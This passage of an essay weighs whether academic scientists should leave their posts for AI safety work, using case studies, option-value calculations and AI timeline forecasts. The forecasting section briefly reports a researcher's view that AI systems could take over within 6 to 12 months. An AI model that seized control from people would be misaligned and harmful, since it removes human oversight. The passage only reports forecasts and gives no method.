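Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is the clearest example of a professor from a neighbouring subject who went into AI safety and came back. In June 2022, his blog post *OpenAI!* (Aaronson, 2022) announced that he would take a one-year leave to study the theoretical foundations of AI safety at OpenAI. He was 41 and had spent most of his career on quantum computing. He kept 30% of his time for his quantum research centre, students and postdocs, worked mostly from his home in Texas, and planned to return to full-time teaching and quantum research when the leave ended.

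Aaronson's leave lasted longer than he had planned. When a student who had hoped to take his quantum course asked whether he would still teach it, he suggested waiting until the 2023–24 academic year. In January 2024 he was still on leave, and he told The Texas Orator (2024) that it was for "a couple of years". World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson* describes him as having spent two years at OpenAI and lists an endowed chair at Texas, so his post was safe.

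Aaronson was able to continue safety research after he left OpenAI. Good Ventures lists a grant of $1.65 million over three years to the University of Texas for research he leads on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. He chose AI safety partly because it was close to his old subject, and he expected to apply the same kind of theory to AI.

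David Duvenaud was a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto when he went to Anthropic in June 2023. He led a team of five that designed tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models, and he left in October 2024. The university calls his time at Anthropic an extended sabbatical, and his CV lists his Toronto post as continuous since 2016.

His funding held up well. He received a C$500,000 chair in 2024, while he was partly away, and a C$750,000 renewal of another chair in 2026. His CV lists four refereed papers for 2024, two for 2025 and one so far for 2026. He had published seven in 2020 but only two in 2022, so the decline began before he went to Anthropic. Several of the recent papers are about AI safety, and some of the work he did at the company could be published.

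Duvenaud returned to his job but not to his old research. He used to develop new kinds of neural networks, and according to MATS's *David Duvenaud*, he now works mainly on how to keep governments and other institutions serving people after AI overtakes human ability. A tenured professor can change subjects like this without being rehired. His colleague Roger Grosse has also worked extensively with Anthropic while holding a post at Toronto, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Safeguarding the future*, so Duvenaud's new interests were not unusual in his department.

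Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a longer and less settled absence. He spent nearly three years on leave at OpenAI, until May 2026. He set up its Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks before release. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company moved him to a different research role the following year. A scientist who takes leave to do safety work may therefore spend much of it on something else.

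Madry announced a new venture on the economic effects of AI when he left OpenAI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*. He could pursue that subject at MIT or outside it. His case is good evidence that a leading university will sometimes tolerate a long leave, but it is too early to judge how well he could resume his earlier academic work.

### Why the famous cases are misleading

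All three men had permanent posts and took leave, so none of them had to persuade a hiring committee to take him back. They also worked on computers or with pen and paper, in subjects that AI companies and computer science departments both value. Someone who resigned from a chemistry department to follow their example would have neither advantage when trying to return.

The visible cases of return can mislead even if each is reported accurately. Suppose 100 scientists go into AI safety, 20 on leave and 80 by resigning. If 18 of those on leave return to their universities and 8 of those who resigned find new faculty jobs, 18 of the 26 returners (69%) will have come back from leave. Someone who met only the returners would hear mostly about easy returns from leave, though only 10% of those who resigned found new faculty jobs.

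Scientists who apply for faculty jobs and fail seldom write about it, and a rejected applicant who still has a job in AI safety has good reason to keep quiet. We therefore cannot judge from public accounts how many applicants fail. But people who stay away have not necessarily tried to return and failed. Daniel Murfet, for example, has not tried. Many of the 72 scientists in the example above who never returned to a resigned post might have been happy where they were.

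The University of Virginia case is better evidence for someone who plans to resign, because the writer had to win a new job. But they had spent six years in work related to data science and biology, and had published throughout. The case suggests that a return is possible with years of preparation, but a single success can't show how likely it is.

### Moving on to another safety job

A scientist whose first job in AI safety ends can also look for another job in the field, rather than return to her old university. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023 to join what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. He started there in April 2024 and was a research director, then chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explained that he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit. By 2026 he was chief scientist of Resolution, the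 large alignment organisation that Timaeus joined, according to his introduction on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

When Irving left DeepMind to advise on policy, he thought he was giving up technical safety research, because most of the work he wanted to do seemed to need a company's models. He later called this a bad judgement. Some work does need that access, but he found much more scope for independent research than he had expected. This is encouraging for anyone who fears they couldn't continue safety research after leaving a company.

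But he was already an experienced machine-learning researcher, and all three employers wanted roughly the same expertise. When he left the institute, he encouraged people with experience at research-director level to apply for his job. A scientist who had entered the field two years earlier would rarely qualify. Resolution also mainly wants experienced researchers and does not plan to take people who need a lot of mentoring.

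Some outsiders can count their old subject as experience. Resolution wants to use complexity theory, game theory and the mathematics of learning, so a theorist in one of these areas could be a strong candidate fairly soon. The theoretical physicist in the earlier example might manage it if he had spent his two years on a problem close to statistical physics, but the cell biologist would have far fewer openings.

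She could also look for work outside AI safety. A drug company may want a biologist who understands machine learning, and a data science school may be more interested in her than a cell biology department would be. Neither job would give her back her old lab, but both would use more of her training than starting over would. With these options, leaving puts her income at less risk than her academic career.

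### Estimates for the three researchers

There is so little direct evidence that any estimate of how reversible the move is depends on assumptions. The figures below assume that a researcher spends two years in AI safety, then up to three years trying to re-establish an academic career. They are rough judgements, and a person's reputation, country and field could change them greatly.

| | What counts as a return | Estimated chance |
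|---|---|---|
| Theorist on leave | His old tenured post | About 95% |
| Theorist who resigned | A tenured post at a comparable university | About 40% |
| Cell biologist on leave | Tenure and a working lab | About 33% |
| Cell biologist who resigned | Tenure and a working lab, eventually | About 13% |
| Neuroscience postdoc | Another research contract in neuroscience | About 75% |

The theorist on leave is in much the same position as Aaronson, since he has a post waiting and no lab to rebuild. The remaining 5% allows for his department closing or a dispute over the terms of his leave. The risk would grow if he needed to extend the leave.

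If he resigns, he needs a department that wants a senior theorist in his area and can afford one. Suppose five suitable posts come up in three years and he has a one in ten chance of getting each. His chance of at least one offer is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. He might do better if his safety work had made him well known, and worse if he could not move to another city. He could improve his chances by accepting a tenured post at a less prestigious university, but that would not restore his old position.

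The cell biologist on leave would almost certainly get her probationary post back, but she wants tenure and a lab. If she sends NIH four applications, some of them before she returns, her chance of at least one grant at the 2025 success rate is about 43%. If there is also a three in four chance that a colleague has helped her students finish the papers she needs, her chance of having both the grant and the papers is about 32%. This estimate could be too low, because a university might give her tenure without a new grant, or her pending application might succeed. It could also be too high, because even with her tenure clock paused, she has only about a year after her return before the committee needs her file.

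To return after resigning, the cell biologist must first find another tenure-track job, competing with people who have published in cell biology every year. Even if she has a one in four chance of finding one, and then an even chance of building a second lab and earning tenure in the shorter time allowed, her overall chance is about one in eight.

Joy could imagine returning only as a postdoctoral trainee, which for the postdoc would mean no loss of rank. Many neuroscience labs need people who can analyse large data sets, so two years of machine learning could even help with the next application. This is why the estimated chance of another contract is as high as 75%, although grant cuts have made such jobs scarcer. But the postdoc's chance of a faculty job was probably low before leaving, and two years without neuroscience papers might halve it. Publishing the unfinished neuroscience work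 before the current contract ends would protect that chance better than anything the postdoc could do after leaving.

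## Moving now, trying first or waiting

A 40% chance of getting back into a university might be enough for one scientist but far too low for another, depending on how valuable the new work could be, how soon she would find out whether she is good at it, and how many years the results will matter. Economists combine these factors in one calculation using option value, which is the value of being able to change one's mind after learning more.

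### Decisions that are hard to undo

The idea comes partly from arguments about wilderness. A government can put off damming a valley and still build the dam ten years later, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the valley's worth should place extra value on preservation because it keeps the choice open, even if the planner does not mind taking risks. The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value and defines it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo and waiting offers a chance to learn something.

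Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in a 1994 book, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examined how their version relates to the older one. An example by the economist Jinhua Zhao shows how valuable waiting can be. A project costs $84 and will pay either $5 or $15 a year forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the average payment of $10 a year is worth $100 today, so investing now gains $16 on average. An investor who waits a year to learn which payment it will be can skip the project if the payment is $5. If it is $15, investing gains $150 − $84 = $66. After allowing for the 50% chance of that outcome and the year's delay, waiting is worth $30 today, almost twice the gain from investing now.

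Zhao includes choices that are costly to reverse as well as impossible ones, which suits a resignation, since a professor who resigns may find another post. But the comparison with careers is weaker because the investor learns the payment just by waiting, while a cell biologist who stays in her lab for another year learns very little about her talent for AI safety, which she has to try to find out. Option value therefore gives her a reason to keep a way back, but not necessarily to wait.

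### A ten-year example

Suppose a scientist produces 1 unit of value a year in her current job and has ten working years to plan for. If she moves into AI safety, there is a 25% chance that she will be good at it and produce 3 units a year. Otherwise she will produce nothing. After her first year in the field, she will know whether she is good at it.

| Choice | Calculation | Value over ten years |
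|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| Move, with no way back | 0.25 × 30 | 7.5 |
| Move, with a sure return after one year | 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 9 | 14.25 |
| Try the work part-time for a year, then decide | 1 + 0.25 × 27 + 0.75 × 9 | 14.5 |

Moving is a bad bet unless she can return. The right to return is worth 6.75 units, or nearly seven years of her ordinary work, although there is a one in four chance she will never use it. The part-time trial is slightly better still, because she keeps producing her usual unit during the first year.

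For most people, returning is possible but not certain. If r is the probability that she can return after a failed first year, moving is worth 7.5 + 6.75r, which exceeds 10 when r is greater than about 0.37.

On the earlier rough estimates, which were for two years away rather than one, the tenured theorist clears this threshold easily on leave (95%) and only just if he resigns (40%). The cell biologist falls just short on leave (33%) and far short if she resigns (13%). But she might be refused tenure if she stays, so 10 units is too high an estimate of what she would then produce.

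### Which numbers people disagree about

The threshold of 0.37 moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Chance of return needed for moving to beat staying |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| It takes two years to find out whether she is good at the work | 0.42 |
| Only the first three years count | 0.50 |
| Staying is worth 1.5 units a year | 0.74 |
| The chance of success is 10% | 0.86 |
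| Staying is worth 0.8 units a year | 0.09 |
| Success is worth 5 units a year | None needed |

People who advise scientists to stay in their posts tend to think staying is worth more than 1. A professor who trains safety researchers and speaks publicly about AI is already contributing, so she gives up more by leaving. The pivot penalty also supports their case because it suggests a lower chance of success. Cuts in research grants weaken their case by lowering the value of the current post.

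The case for resigning depends on success in AI safety being worth much more than ordinary research. If success is worth more than 4 units a year, moving beats staying even for someone who can never come back. Advocates of resigning also object to the effort of keeping a way back open. Suppose a scientist who keeps publishing in her old field raises her chance of return from 10% to 50%, but the distraction lowers her chance of success in AI safety from 25% to 20%. If success is worth 3 units a year, publishing raises the value of moving from about 8.2 to 9.6. If success is worth more than about 5.9 units a year, publishing lowers the value of moving. Two people who agree on every fact about universities can therefore disagree about whether to keep publishing in the old field if they value safety research differently.

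Advocates of leave and residencies assume that a short trial is informative. For a professor with a guaranteed return, a part-time trial year beats full-time leave by only a quarter of a unit. That advantage disappears if the trial reduces her output by more than a quarter of a normal year's, or has less than a two in three chance of showing whether she is suited to the work. She might reasonably take full-time leave without the trial year.

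A part-time trial is most useful to people who would find it hardest to return to their field, so someone who would otherwise have to resign has much more to gain from one. With a 40% chance of return, resigning immediately is worth 10.2 units. Working on AI safety one day a week for a year and then deciding is worth more, even if the year has only a one in ten chance of giving a clear answer.

### How soon forecasters expect very powerful AI

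Some forecasters now think that AI will transform research within three years, so counting only the first three years is less extreme than it may sound. Their latest revisions followed a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that it was. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Different analyses of the tests put the pace at between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, and including other companies' models lowers the main estimate to 1.4. Anthropic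 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

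Others also revised their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

A broader group of experts gave far later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made by AI scientists, economists and others between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

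The definitions explain some of this gap. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could do most AI research well before it met that standard in every other office job. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. But definitions and timing don't fully explain a difference of more than twenty years, so a scientist still has to decide which forecast to believe.

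Past accuracy favours shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although checking the result formally could take several years. Forecasters have done better on narrower questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Underestimating progress in mathematics does not prove that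 the same people underestimate it everywhere else, but it is a good reason not to plan a career around 2050 alone.

Even the forecasters with the shortest timelines change their minds often. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the three forecasters' views had barely changed. Less than three months later, they revised their forecasts sharply, because the speed-up they inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. A scientist who resigns because of one update cannot undo that when the next one comes out.

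### What short forecasts mean for a newcomer

In the example, having fewer years that count raises the required chance of return only modestly, because it reduces what a scientist would produce by staying as well as what she would produce by succeeding in AI safety. If she thinks it equally likely that only three years count or that all ten do, she needs a 39% chance of return, barely more than before. If she is 90% sure that only three years count, she needs 46%.

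Short forecasts have a much larger effect if early work is worth more than later work. Suppose the theorist could resign today with a 40% chance of return, or wait a year for approved leave with a 95% chance. Over ten years, waiting is worth about 13.5 units and resigning 10.2. Resigning would be better only if a successful first year were worth 16 units instead of 3, but 4.5 would be enough if only three years count. Someone who expects companies to make their most dangerous decisions in 2027 could easily value that year's work at more than 4.5 units.

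Jurkovic (2026) argues for urgency in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. Jurkovic thinks the median forecast for superintelligence may now be early 2028, and that in many scenarios preventing a catastrophe would require a pause or a much slower pace of development within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic argues that most people in AI safety without technical jobs are pursuing plans that will produce results too late, and that they should try to persuade companies or governments to slow down. For technical people outside the companies, Jurkovic favours measuring AI progress and investigating incidents.

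The same dates make a career change harder to justify. If only three years count and a newcomer spends the first learning machine learning, she has two productive years left. With success worth 3 units a year, moving is then worth only as much as staying, even if she is guaranteed a way back to her old field. Without that guarantee, success would have to be worth more than 6 units a year for moving to be the better choice. A biologist who needs eighteen months to become competent at interpretability would finish after the period that worries Jurkovic most.

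Some useful work needs little retraining. A biologist can already judge whether an AI model gives dangerous advice about pathogens, and a professor can talk to journalists or legislators this month. Someone who believes the shortest forecasts should therefore look for work that uses what she already knows, and she may be able to do some of it without leaving her job. A larger change of subject makes more sense for someone who expects AI to take longer, because she would have time to do enough work in the new subject to justify the training.

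The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Preparation is worth most if the urgent work of campaigners or governments succeeds in slowing it down, because the world will then need safety researchers for longer, and someone who spent 2027 in training could be very useful in 2030.

A scientist who delays applying may also wait longer than she intends. According to cleverhack, many research programmes had already closed applications for the winter by October 2026, and most run only once or twice a year. A professor who puts off an application by a month may therefore lose six months or a year, on top of the time her university needs to approve the absence. Applying commits her to little, since a residency is itself a trial of the work and she can still turn it down.

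A fixed date for reviewing the decision can help both people who are waiting and people who have moved. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggested that people worried about AI should pause and seriously reconsider if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025. That now looks unlikely because AI has advanced so much since then, but setting a review date is still useful. Before she leaves, a scientist could write down what she expects to have achieved after twelve months and what would make her go back. Otherwise she may keep postponing her return until her right to it expires.

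### Levitt's coin-toss experiment

Option value explains why a sensible person might hesitate, but people can also hesitate for too long. The economist Steven Levitt tested this by inviting undecided visitors to toss a virtual coin on his website. Their questions ranged from whether to change their hair colour to whether to divorce, according to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016). Heads meant making the change and tails meant not making it. Participants tossed about 22,500 coins, and Levitt asked them two and six months later what they had done and how happy they were on a scale of ten.

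People who made a change were happier than those who didn't, but this alone proves little, because those with the best prospects may have been the most willing to change. The coin landed heads or tails regardless of people's prospects, so any difference between the two groups should come from the advice they received. For important decisions, people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change, according to 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment*. Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, found that they were also happier six months later and more satisfied with their decisions.

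The estimated effect of the change itself is the difference in average happiness between the groups divided by the difference in the share of people who changed, which was 0.11. If the heads group were 0.2 points happier, the effect for those who changed because of the coin would be 0.2 / 0.11, or about 1.8 points. A chance difference of 0.1 points between the groups would therefore shift the estimate by almost a whole point. The estimate for quitting a job was a gain of 5.2 points out of ten, which is so large that it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

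The experiment is a limited guide for professors. The participants chose to take part, reported their own happiness, and were undecided enough to let a coin toss influence them. Most people who quit an ordinary job can find a similar one, but a tenured professor often can't. Six months is also too short for the main drawbacks of leaving to appear. A cell biologist might be happy with her new work then but regret the move three years later, when she applies for a faculty job. And Levitt measured happiness, which may have little to do with how much good someone's research does.

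His results apply best to choices that are close and fairly easy to undo, such as whether to apply for a residency or ask for a semester's leave. They also suggest that someone who has been considering AI safety for two years could usefully ask whether she has learned anything in the past year that could change her decision. Waiting has option value only while she is learning such things, and otherwise it has the drawbacks of delay without the benefit.

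### One's own career or the benefit to the world

So far, value could mean anything a scientist cares about. Some people count the effects on their own lives, including income, security and enjoyment of the work. Others count benefits to everyone equally, which philosophers call impartial value. The choice between these measures can change whether a move looks worthwhile.

In the earlier example, the scientist has a 25% chance of success. For her, a successful career in AI safety might be only slightly better than her present one, say 1.2 units a year. Moving with a guaranteed return is then worth 0.25 × 12 + 6.75 = 9.75, compared with 10 for staying, so she should stay even if her university promises to take her back. For the world, a success might be worth 20 units a year. Moving with no way back is then worth 50, five times as much as staying, and her chance of return hardly matters.

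The risk is also different for the world than for the individual scientist. If 20 scientists each have an independent 25% chance of success, about five will probably succeed, and the chance that none will is only 0.3%, so the group's benefit to the world is fairly reliable. But the 15 or so who fail each bear the whole loss to their own careers and cannot share in the others' success. A donor who wants more scientists to try could therefore achieve a lot by paying for ways back, such as a temporary replacement at the university or a year's salary for someone looking for a new post.

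Impartial value does not always favour moving, because it depends on how much difference one person makes. If a safety institute would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, most of her success there would have happened without her. Likewise, if she resigns and the university hires an equally good cell biologist, the world loses little cell biology, although she loses her career in it. The example also gives failure a value of zero, but the value could be negative if a scientist helps a company build dangerous AI faster.

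Neither measure accounts well for her doctoral students. Their lost years are minor compared with a catastrophe and may not harm her own career, but she accepted responsibility for these students in particular. Many people would think she owed them a proper replacement supervisor before she left, regardless of the calculation.

Few scientists are wholly selfish or wholly impartial, and a person with children and a mortgage may not be able to accept a large personal loss even for a good cause. She could first decide what she must keep, such as a steady income or the ability to live in a particular city, and rule out any move that seriously risks it. She could then choose the remaining option that would do the most good. The theorist might then take leave but not resign, while the postdoc, who has less to lose, could accept a riskier position.
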